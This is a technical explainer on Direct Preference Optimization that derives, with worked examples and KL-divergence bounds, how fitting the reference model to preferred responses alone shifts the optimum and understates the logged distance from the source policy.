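# Consequences of building the reference policy from preferred responses only

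## How preference training uses a reference model, and why some are built from winners

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, people or other models mark the better response in each pair, and the model is trained to produce more responses like the preferred ones. Most methods also keep the model close to a frozen starting point, called the reference model, so that it does not start producing text that scores well but reads badly.

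The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

Ideally, the reference is the model that wrote the responses, but often only the original laboratory has that model. A common substitute is to train another language model on the preferred responses alone and freeze the result. This is slightly odd because preference training is supposed to measure change from the reference, and this reference has already been trained on the half of the preference data that annotators picked.

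### A preference pair and what it says about reward

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Response A is "Blot it, then soak it in cold water." Response B is "Wash it as usual." An annotator picks A, so the prompt and the two responses form a preference pair with A as the winner and B as the loser. A language model in this setting is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model gives only A and B, each half the time.

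The simplest way to use the pair is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of A and ignores B. More generally, SFT raises the probability of whatever example responses the developer supplies. With enough data and capacity, the model reproduces the distribution of its examples, including the proportions of good and mediocre ones.

Annotators disagree, so suppose that three out of four pick A. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, translates such frequencies into rewards. It assumes that each response y has a hidden reward r(y) and that

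P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A win rate of three in four means that A's reward exceeds B's by log 3, about 1.1. Only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the win rate where it was. Real comparisons can be noisier than this. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that researchers at Anthropic agreed with their own crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

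### The penalty for leaving the reference

Before DPO, the standard procedure was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to push the policy toward high reward. But reward alone is a bad target. In the stain example, the reward-maximizing policy answers A every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward function, because the objective doesn't reward keeping a range of answers.

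The usual remedy is to charge the policy for its distance from the reference. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the unit is the nat. If the reference splits its answers evenly between A and B, a policy that answers A 75% of the time is 0.13 nats away. At 90% the distance is 0.37 nats, and a policy that always answers A is 0.69 nats away. The average runs over the policy's own responses, so the charge is heavy for producing text that the reference almost never produces and fairly light for dropping some of what the reference does produce.

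The full objective is then to maximize

E_(y∼π)[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

the expected reward minus β times the divergence. A smaller β lets the policy move further. The pull back toward the reference is the KL anchor.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave several purposes for this penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of it to language models. The penalty preserves variety and keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it was also part of the task, because the labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. How well the penalty keeps the policy in the valid region depends on the choice of reference. A reward model is trustworthy near the responses that annotators compared, and so near the source policy, π_0, the model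 or mixture of models that wrote them. Ziegler and colleagues first sampled responses from their reference model, so π_ref and π_0 were initially the same. A different reference still limits how far the policy moves, but it gives less assurance that the reward model is valid near that reference.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, or π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

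Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. π* is the optimum because the objective can be rewritten as −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z. The second term does not depend on π, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On that reading, a reference trained on the winners is a prior that already incorporates some of the evidence.

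With β = 1, the odds of answer A in the stain example go from even to three to one, so the optimal policy answers A 75% of the time. With β = 0.5 the odds are nine to one, and with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, they are 59,049 to one. Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero however high its reward.

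### From the solution to the DPO loss

DPO comes from running this formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term β log Z, which would require a sum over every possible response, cancels. Write y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, and put the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*. The probability of the annotator's choice is then

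σ(β log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over the preference pairs. The quantity β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) is the implicit reward. It replaces the separate reward model, and training does not require sampling from the policy.

The expression inside σ can be rearranged as β times the difference between two margins. The policy margin is the policy's log-probability of the winner minus that of the loser, and it changes during training. The reference margin is the same quantity computed with the reference model. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference's contribution as a constant offset for each example.

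Training normally starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference. The two margins are then equal, the loss on every pair is log 2, and the implicit reward of every response is zero. This holds whether the reference gives the winner and loser equal probability or makes the winner a thousand times more probable. Preferences already present in the reference therefore do not lower the DPO loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying that DPO fits how the policy should deviate from its starting point.

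Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The weight on the pair is σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner), which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy comes to fit the pair. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) identifies a problem with this weighting. If the reference makes the loser 20 times as probable as the winner, and training has reduced the ratio to 10, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. But it has improved relative to the reference, so with β = 1 the weight has already fallen from a half to a third. With β = 0.1 it has only fallen to 0.48, so the size of the problem depends heavily on β. A reference with fewer such pairs would reduce the problem, which is one possible argument for training it on winners, though not the one given in the original DPO paper.

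### The winners-only recipe

In the ideal DPO procedure, the developer samples two responses per prompt from the reference model, has people compare them, and trains on the result. Rafailov and colleagues recognized that most users would rather take a public preference dataset off the shelf. For that case they gave a rule. If the SFT model that generated the responses is available, use it as the reference. If it is not, fit the reference to the preferred responses by maximum likelihood:

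π_ref = argmax_π E[log π(y_w)].

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on only the preferred responses produces a winners-only reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* justifies this procedure as a way to reduce the distribution shift between the true reference, which is unavailable, and the one DPO uses.

They applied the rule in one of their three experiments. The data were Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant, each ending in two responses and a preference label. They had no SFT model for these data, so they fine-tuned the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B on the winners and used the result as the reference for DPO. Here they described the aim slightly differently, as bringing the responses within the model's distribution. A pretrained model with no training as an assistant needs this step even if matching the source of the responses is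 not a goal.

Rafailov and colleagues described the author of these responses as a large but unknown language model. It was really several models. Bai and colleagues collected the data in stages, mostly with models of 52 billion parameters:

| Which models wrote the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained to act as if it had a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers | 44,000 | 42,000 |
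| The same kind of model, with a preference model choosing the best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| A succession of RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The missing source policy is therefore a mixture, and no single checkpoint would have been the right reference for the whole collection. Some of the responses had passed a preference filter before any annotator saw them. In the best-of-16 stage, even the responses that annotators rejected had already been chosen over about fifteen others.

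The stated reason supports training on responses from the dataset, which should bring a model like Pythia closer to the source in format, length and subject matter. It doesn't explain using only the winners. The losers came from the same collection process, so training on both responses in each pair would target π_0 more directly. Training on winners alone targets π_w, the distribution of responses the annotators preferred. Rafailov and colleagues give no reason for leaving the losers out. Perhaps it seemed perverse to them to start by training a model on rejected responses. They also used the winners-only model as a baseline, called Preferred-FT.

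The practice has since become common. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) presents the winner as the typical SFT target when starting from a preference dataset, and the resulting model as the reference. The DPO guide from Thinking Machines, a company that sells model training as a service, advises that the base model should already be in-distribution with the preference data and suggests a light SFT phase as one way to get there. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) says that the reference is in practice the SFT model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that it often is. These general accounts are less specific, because "the SFT model" can mean either a model trained on independent demonstrations or one trained on the winners of the same pairs that DPO will use next.

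### Who wrote the winners

The effect of training on preferred responses depends on where those responses came from and what the model had already learned. The DPO paper's experiments illustrate three situations.

Sometimes the model being trained generated the winners itself. For their sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, formed all six pairs from each four, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the winners. They already had the model that generated the responses, so they used it as the reference instead of a substitute. If a developer does fine-tune such a model on its own winners, the examples differ from its ordinary output only through the selection, so any systematic change is toward the judge's preferences.

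In the dialogue experiment, the winners came from models that the researchers did not have and that were larger than the model they were training. SFT on such winners teaches the model to write like the source models and also shifts it toward what annotators picked, and the finished checkpoint does not show how much of the change comes from each. In some recent datasets, the winners and losers come from different models. Lambert reports that for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the developers took the winners from Qwen 3 32B and the losers from Qwen 3 0.6B, a far smaller model. The winner distribution in such data is roughly the larger model's output, so SFT on winners amounts to imitating the larger model.

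In the remaining case, the model has already had ordinary SFT on other data, and training on the winners is an extra stage. In the summarization experiment, the starting model was GPT-J fine-tuned on human-written summaries of forum posts. The annotators had compared summaries from a different, similarly trained model, so strictly speaking the true reference was missing here too. Rafailov and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT model as the reference instead of applying their substitute, and they fine-tuned on the winners just to produce the Preferred-FT baseline. A developer in this case already has a reasonable reference, and must decide whether to freeze it as is or train it on the winners first.

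### What is in dispute, and what could settle it

In the stain example, suppose that every pair shows both responses and A wins three times out of four. A reference fitted to the winners then answers A 75% of the time, where the source did so 50% of the time. With that reference, DPO with β = 1 has its optimum at 90%. Whether that is a problem depends on what the developer wanted and on how closely real training follows the formula. It also raises the questions of how far SFT on winners has already moved a model toward the annotators' preferences before DPO begins, and what the KL anchor still protects after that shift. If annotators favor, say, long answers for bad reasons, the two stages might each add to that bias. Measuring distance from a reference that has already moved might also hide overoptimization, in which further optimization of a proxy for quality lowers true quality.

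Some consequences of building the reference policy from preferred responses only can be derived exactly, under assumptions such as unlimited data and a policy that reaches its optimum. Reinforcement learning has a longer record of research on filtered imitation, which is supervised training on only the examples that pass a quality filter. That research often uses rewards that are clearer than human preference and tasks that are very different from conversation.

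*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) ran DPO on two models and two datasets of human-written responses, starting either from the unchanged model or from one first fitted to the human responses. When DPO started from the fitted models, it moved their output away from human responses in all four combinations of model and dataset. When it started from the unchanged models, it moved the output closer in three of the four. The starting point can therefore reverse the effect of training on the same preference data. However, the fitting stage used responses from a pool that included both winners and losers, so the result does not isolate the effect of leaving the losers out.

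Published training pipelines show which reference policy developers chose for models that people use. They are weaker evidence about the consequences of that choice, because a developer who is satisfied with one reference has little reason to repeat the training with another.

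## What a model learns from winners alone

In the stain example, every pair contained both responses, so a model trained on the winners answered A 75% of the time. In practice, a developer usually samples two responses from the source policy, and sometimes both are the same. If A and B are equally likely, a quarter of the pairs contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and half contain one of each. A wins three-quarters of the mixed pairs, so it makes up 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the winners.

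The same calculation works for any set of responses. It gives the distribution that SFT on winners would reach with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit that distribution exactly. Any formula or number below without a named source is an original derivation, not a published result.

### The distribution of winners

Take a single prompt and two responses sampled independently from π_0. The annotator picks between them as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. For a particular response y to be the winner, the source has to produce it and it has to beat the other response, y′. It can be either the first or the second of the pair, which gives a factor of two:

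π_w(y) = π_0(y) · 2E[σ(r(y) − r(y′))],

where the average runs over responses y′ from π_0. The expectation is the probability that y beats a random response from the source. Call it q(y), the average win probability. Then π_w(y) = π_0(y) · 2q(y), so training on winners multiplies each response's probability by twice its average win probability.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, derived a more general formula. They were interested in image generators such as Midjourney, which shows a user four images and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images end up in public datasets, and later models train on them. If the user chooses among K samples with probabilities proportional to exp(r), the chosen samples have the distribution

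π_K(y) = π_0(y) · E[K exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y_1)) + … + exp(r(y_(K−1))))],

where y_1 to y_(K−1) are the other samples. With K = 2, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(y)) gives the winner formula above.

The result also holds without the Bradley-Terry model. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, obtained it for any preference rule, with the actual probability that y beats y′ in place of σ(r(y) − r(y′)). This is useful because real preferences can be circular, in which case no single reward explains them.

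For a worked example, suppose a source policy has three possible responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. The best response is the rarest. Its average win probability is

0.5 · σ(2) + 0.3 · σ(1) + 0.2 · σ(0) ≈ 0.440 + 0.219 + 0.100 = 0.760,

so its probability among the winners is 0.2 × 2 × 0.760 ≈ 0.304. The table gives the full distribution, along with some others that will come up below.

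| Distribution | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | KL from source (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Winners | 0.355 | 0.342 | 0.304 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Losers | 0.645 | 0.258 | 0.096 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Winners when the higher reward always wins | 0.250 | 0.390 | 0.360 | 1.11 | 0.14 |
| Choices among a very large number of samples | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |

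The worst response is still narrowly the most common one after training on winners. It wins whenever the source produces it twice in the same comparison, and it wins some other comparisons because the annotator is noisy.

### How far the winners can be from the source

An average win probability cannot exceed one, so a response's probability can at most double. If the source writes an excellent answer once in a thousand attempts, a model that matches the winners writes it at most twice in a thousand. There is no similar limit on how much a response's probability can shrink, and it can fall nearly to zero if the response always loses to every other response.

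As a model trained only on selected responses matches them more closely, its expected quality on the training prompts approaches their average quality. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces this limit to the loss function, which gives every selected response the same weight however good it is and so does not push the model toward the best ones.

When the rewards are close together, σ(z) is about 1/2 + z/4, and the multiplying factor simplifies to

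2q(y) ≈ 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/2,

where r̄ is the mean reward under π_0. In the example this gives factors of 0.65, 1.15 and 1.65, against exact values of 0.71, 1.14 and 1.52. The solution to the KL-regularized objective has a similar approximation, 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β. So, for small reward differences, training on winners has about the same target as KL-regularized training with β = 2. That is a gentle push, since the DPO paper's default is β = 0.1.

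The KL divergence has a limit too, which is easiest to see when annotators never make mistakes. The winner is then the better of two samples. This is best-of-n sampling with n = 2, where best-of-n means generating n responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n samples and the source, not the exact value researchers had long taken it to be. For n = 2, the bound is log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.193 nats.

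The bound is nearly exact when each response is improbable, which is usually true of long responses. If no response has a probability above 1%, Beirami and colleagues' results imply that the true value for n = 2 is within 0.04 nats of the bound. The stain example is very different because it has only two responses and half the pairs contain duplicates. Even an annotator who always preferred A would raise A's probability only to 75%, a divergence of 0.13 nats.

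The same limit applies to real annotators, who are noisy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a trick that helps prove this. If we add an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each response's reward and always choose the response with the higher total, each response wins exactly as often as it would under Bradley-Terry. A noisy comparison is therefore equivalent to an errorless comparison between responses that each carry a random bonus. The 0.193 bound applies to the response and its bonus together, and ignoring the bonus cannot increase a KL divergence. So the winners are never more than 0.193 nats from the source, and noise usually makes the divergence much smaller.

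For comparison, the bound for the best-of-16 filter behind some of Anthropic's dialogue data is 1.84 nats. The annotators' later choice within each pair could add much less than the filter may already have added.

### How often winners beat ordinary samples

It is easier to picture how often a winner would beat a fresh sample from the source than to picture a KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that for best-of-n this rate is at most n/(n + 1). Intuitively, the best of n samples has n chances out of n + 1 of still being the best when one more sample is added. With n = 2, winners beat source samples at most two times in three.

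Zhang and Ranganath found an exact expression that also covers noisy labels:

win rate = 1/2 + 2 Var(q),

where the variance is over responses from the source, averaged over prompts. If annotators like all of the source's responses equally, q is always one half and training on winners achieves nothing. If annotators are errorless and the source has a great many different responses, q is spread evenly between zero and one. Its variance is then 1/12, which gives two-thirds again. In the three-response example the win rate is 55%. There is also a handy rule of thumb for small shifts: the KL divergence in nats is about equal to the win rate minus one half. In the example these are 0.050 and 0.051.

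The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers gives a crude estimate of how large the shift could be with ordinary human labels. The estimate assumes that the two groups had the same preferences and differed only through independent noise. If each judge picks the first response in a pair with probability p, two judges agree with probability 1/2 + 2(p − 1/2)², so 63% agreement means that (p − 1/2)² averages 0.065. Var(q) is at most half of that, because q averages over opponents. The win rate is therefore no higher than 56.5%, and the KL divergence is roughly 0.065 nats or less. If the researchers and crowdworkers also wanted different things, the crowdworkers' own labels could have been more consistent, and the shift larger.

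Zhang and Ranganath tested their formula with the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B. They first fine-tuned it on the outputs in a preference dataset, then replaced the human labels with those of a judge model so they would know the preference probabilities. On data from OpenAssistant, an open collection of assistant conversations, the win rate after SFT on winners was in line with the prediction. RLHF did much worse than its theoretical optimum, which the researchers attribute to difficulties in optimization. SFT's target win rate is lower, but SFT seems to reach it more reliably. However, the same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment is a better test of the mathematics than of whether people would like the model more.

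### Choosing among more than two responses

Pairs are the standard format for preference data, but the general formula shows what would change if annotators had more options. With K samples, a response's probability can rise by a factor of up to K. As K grows, the average of exp(r) over the samples settles down to its mean under the source, and Ferbach and colleagues' formula becomes

π_∞(y) = π_0(y) exp(r(y)) / E[exp(r)].

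This is exactly the solution of the KL-regularized objective with β = 1. If the developer retrains the model on the chosen responses and repeats the procedure, the exponentials multiply, so the result after t rounds is the same as KL-regularized training from the original source with β = 1/t. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (October 2026) includes a proof of the single-round limit.

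Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, since the model only imitates examples and has no access to the reward or the rejected samples. The reward affects training through the selection of those examples. In the limit, SFT on the chosen responses is equivalent to SFT on all of the source's samples, each weighted by exp(r), which is a form of reward-weighted regression. With pairs, the weight is the average win probability instead.

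*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the many-choice limit and the distribution of winners from K choices shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the three-response example, the limit is 0.32 nats from the source and 0.13 nats from the winners of a choice between two, so a single comparison covers more than half of the distance by this measure. The theorem guarantees that the divergence is below 0.01 nats by K = 75.

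For small reward differences, one round of choosing among K samples resembles KL-regularized training with β = K/(K − 1). This is 2 for pairs and falls to 1 for large K, so adding options can at most double the push toward higher reward. Adding rounds has a larger effect, and a developer could match the target of DPO at β = 0.1 with about ten rounds in the many-choice limit, or about twenty with pairs, sampling new responses from the latest model each time. Ferbach and colleagues showed that with unlimited rounds, the model ends up producing only the highest-reward responses that the source could write. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) reaches the same limit when it ignores differences between the people choosing. Repeated selection can also amplify the choosers' biases, but the winners-only recipe has just one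 round.

### Training on the losers as well

Every pair contains one winner and one loser. Choose between them with a coin toss and the result is simply a random response from the source, whatever rule the annotator followed. Therefore

(π_w(y) + π_l(y)) / 2 = π_0(y).

Losers have the distribution π_l(y) = π_0(y) · 2(1 − q(y)). Averaging this with the winners' distribution cancels q and leaves π_0. In the example, the worst response has a probability of 0.355 among winners and 0.645 among losers, which average to 0.5, its probability under π_0.

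This identity requires much weaker assumptions than the rest of the section. It holds even if annotators are noisy, biased or inconsistent. The two responses need not be independent, and they can come from different models, in which case π_0 is the mixture of those models.

If the aim is to match the source of the responses, as Rafailov and colleagues intended, SFT on both responses in every pair, weighted equally, has exactly the right target. It needs no extra data and uses twice as many examples as SFT on winners alone. Collecting more pairs does not bring a reference trained only on winners any closer to the source.

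The remaining gap, though, is at most 0.193 nats when both responses come independently from the same policy, and noisy labels make it smaller. A pretrained model that has never acted as an assistant is probably much further from the source. So a winners-only reference can match the source far better than the pretrained model does and still be slightly worse than a reference trained on both responses.

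### Where the formula stops describing real training

All of these bounds compare the winners with the source policy. They don't limit how far SFT moves the model being trained, unless that model is the source. For a model that starts at π_start, the change in a response's log-probability is

log(π_w(y)/π_start(y)) = log(π_0(y)/π_start(y)) + log 2q(y).

The second term, the effect of the annotators' choices, can add at most 0.69 nats to an entire response, while the first term, imitation of the source, has no such limit. If each token of a 100-token response is 10% more probable under the source than under the starting model, imitation adds 9.5 nats. In the DPO paper's dialogue experiment, where Pythia-2.8B was trained on responses from much larger assistants, imitation probably accounted for most of the change.

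*ORPO* (2024), which proposes a method without a reference model, reports an experiment that fits this account. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the winners from Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probability of the losers rose along with that of the winners, and sometimes ended up higher. If OPT-350M had written these responses itself, ideal training would have lowered the losers' average log-probability by at least as much as it raised the winners'. This is because the average change over all the responses would be the average of log 2q, which can't be positive when 2q has a mean of one, and half of the responses are losers. The paper attributes the result to the lack of any penalty on rejected responses. The loss does lack one, but OPT-350M had written neither response in each pair, and learning to write like Anthropic's assistants would make both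 more likely even with perfect data.

In the datasets with winners from Qwen 3 32B and losers from Qwen 3 0.6B, the winner distribution can differ from the even mixture of the two models by up to log 2, or 0.69 nats. The identity for winners plus losers still holds, but the resulting reference imitates a weak model half the time, which a developer would have little reason to want.

Discarding pairs with identical responses because they contain no preference also changes the result. Suppose a source answers A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time, and annotators always prefer A. Once the identical pairs are removed, every remaining winner is A, so its probability rises from 10% to 100%. This hardly matters for long responses, which are rarely identical, but it could matter for multiple-choice questions or short factual answers.

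A more common problem is that preference datasets often have only one pair per prompt. The formula describes a distribution over many possible winners, but the training data contain just one. A model with enough capacity can minimize its loss by memorizing that response. If the response were 100 tokens long, with an average negative log-probability of one nat per token under the source, complete memorization would move the model 100 nats from the source on that prompt, more than 500 times the theoretical maximum for winners.

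Such a shift would not follow the reward either. In the stain example, B wins a quarter of the comparisons with A. A comes out ahead over many comparisons, but if the model sees only one and B wins it, the model may memorize B, and SFT gives B the same weight as any other winner. In practice, models generalize across prompts, which averages out some of these accidents. For example, if annotators consistently prefer direct answers, the model can learn that from thousands of different questions. Whether it learns more of the general preference or more of the particular wording depends on the model's size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

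Repeated passes make memorization more likely. In *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, a 2024 paper on models that handle both images and text, the log-probability of the reference answers kept rising throughout SFT. The researchers interpret this as memorization and warn of possible overfitting. Those answers were ground-truth annotations, not winners of comparisons, but SFT treats both the same way. A developer can check for memorization by comparing the log-probability of training winners with that of winners on held-out prompts. Learning the annotators' general preferences should raise both, while memorization mostly raises the first.

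Behavior on new prompts is harder to predict from the formula. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* notes that matching the selected responses on training prompts does not cap performance on unseen ones. If a pretrained model learns from a few thousand winners to answer questions instead of continuing them, it may improve by far more than a factor of two on nearly every prompt.

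## How a winners-only reference moves the KL anchor

Suppose SFT on the winners went perfectly, so that the reference is exactly π_w(y) = π_0(y) · 2q(y), where q(y) is the average win probability of y. Putting this in the place of π_ref in the solution of the KL-regularized objective gives

π*(y) ∝ π_0(y) · 2q(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Tilting a distribution means multiplying it by a factor that grows with some score. The optimal policy is the source tilted twice in the same direction, by 2q(y) during SFT and by exp(r(y)/β) during DPO. If the reference were π_0, only exp(r(y)/β) would appear. The result isn't specific to DPO, since RLHF with the same reference and reward has the same optimum.

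When the rewards are close together, 2q(y) is about 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/2, which is in turn about exp((r(y) − r̄)/2). The mean reward r̄ is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. This leaves

π*(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp((1/β + 1/2) r(y)), approximately.

A winners-only reference raises 1/β to about 1/β + 1/2, so training with a given β has about the same optimum as training from the source with 2β/(2 + β). This effective β is about 0.67 when β is 1 and 0.095 when β is 0.1.

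The three-response example, with source probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, shows the exact effect:

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Mean reward | KL from its reference (nats) | KL from source (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, source as reference | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| β = 1, winners-only reference | 0.100 | 0.263 | 0.636 | 1.54 | 0.275 | 0.541 |
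| β = 0.1, source as reference | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| β = 0.1, winners-only reference | <0.001 | <0.001 | >0.999 | 2.00 | 1.19 | 1.61 |

The choice of reference clearly matters at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 the two policies are practically identical. This is because SFT on the winners adds log(1.52/0.71) ≈ 0.76 to the log-odds of the best response against the worst regardless of β, while DPO adds 2/β, which is 2 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 0.1. The extra tilt from SFT is therefore more than a third of DPO's own effect at β = 1 and less than 4% at β = 0.1.

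### The distance that the penalty leaves out

The table also shows that a policy can be further from the source than its KL divergence from the reference suggests. To see why, split the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence:

log(π(y)/π_0(y)) = log(π(y)/π_w(y)) + log(π_w(y)/π_0(y)).

Averaging over the policy's own responses gives

KL(π‖π_0) = KL(π‖π_w) + E_π[log(π_w/π_0)].

Training penalizes only KL(π‖π_w), the policy's distance from the reference. In the example, with β = 1, a developer who logs this distance sees 0.275 nats, but the policy is 0.541 nats from the source. If the source were the reference, both distances would be 0.323 nats. The winners-only reference therefore lowers the logged distance even though the policy ends up farther from the source.

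In the ideal case, this gap, E_π[log(π_w/π_0)], is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats, because a response's probability among the winners is at most twice its probability under the source. This bound holds for any policy and any annotators, however biased or inconsistent. The gap can be negative for a policy that favors responses the annotators disliked, but at the optimum of the objective it is at least KL(π_w‖π_0), because the policy has moved further toward responses that win often.

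The same identity allows the objective to be rewritten with the source as the anchor:

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_w) = E_π[r(y) + β log 2q(y)] − β KL(π‖π_0).

Using a winners-only reference is equivalent to keeping the source as the reference and adding a bonus of β log 2q(y) to each response's reward. At β = 0.1, the bonus is at most 0.07. In the example, it widens the reward gap between the best and worst responses from 2 to 2.076.

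The KL identity holds for any reference model in place of π_w, but the log 2 limit does not. For example, if SFT has memorized a 100-token answer, a policy that always repeats it can be 100 nats from the source on that prompt but almost 0 nats from its reference. A small reference model can also imitate the source poorly. If it gives the policy's responses lower probability than the source does, the reported distance is larger than the policy's actual distance from the source.

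The distance from π_0 matters if the anchor is meant to keep the policy where annotators' judgments are a reliable guide, while the distance from the pretrained model matters if the anchor is meant to preserve what that model knew. In either case, the model has already moved by the point where the reported KL divergence is zero, which complicates the use of plots of quality against KL to study overoptimization.

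### Why DPO does not subtract what SFT learned

Every pair starts DPO with a gradient weight of one half, even if SFT has already taught the policy some of the preferences. This is because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so those preferences cancel in the loss.

When the best response beat the worst in a pair from the example, the log-probability of the best response minus that of the worst is −0.92 under the source. SFT on the winners raises this margin to −0.15. With either model as the reference, DPO with β = 1 has its optimum at a margin 2 higher than the reference's, so the optimal margin is 1.08 if the reference is the source and 1.85 if it is the winners-only model.

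The double tilt disappears if the policy starts from π_w but the frozen reference is π_0. The optimum is then the same as if the policy had started from π_0. The policy begins with an implicit reward that already favors the best response, so the pair's initial weight is 0.32 instead of 0.5. With β = 0.1 the initial weight would be 0.48, so the early updates would be much the same. A developer who lacks π_0 could approximate it by SFT on both responses in every pair, but this requires training another model.

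Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, separate the policy and the reference in the opposite way. They object to equal initial weights because they think training should favor pairs that the model can learn easily. Their method runs preference training once, uses the resulting model as the reference, and then trains the original SFT model, π_SFT, again on the same pairs. If the first run used DPO and reached its optimum, and the second uses the same β, a pair's initial weight is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), which is 0.75 when the winner's reward is log 3 higher than the loser's. The optimum of the whole procedure is π_SFT(y) exp(2r(y)/β). This is also a double tilt, but a much larger one than SFT on winners produces. At β = 0.1, the repeated training adds another 10 to the multiplier on the reward, while SFT on winners adds about a half.

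In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) periodically replaced the reference with the current policy during training, which they describe as a way to "reset" the optimization. Each replacement makes the implicit rewards zero again, just as freezing a copy after SFT on winners does. If every stage between replacements ran to its optimum, n stages would give π_ref(y) exp(n r(y)/β), but in practice the reference is replaced before the policy reaches the optimum. The researchers argue that moving away from the SFT model is not bad in itself if quality improves. In their Pythia experiments, the SFT model was already a winners-only reference, so their measurements from the "original" policy leave out the move from the source to the winners.

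Even ideal SFT on winners shifts the reference too little to make it rank most pairs correctly. With errorless annotators and a great many different responses, it raises the reference margin by only 1 nat on average, whereas 20 extra tokens at one nat each lower a response's log-probability by 20 nats.

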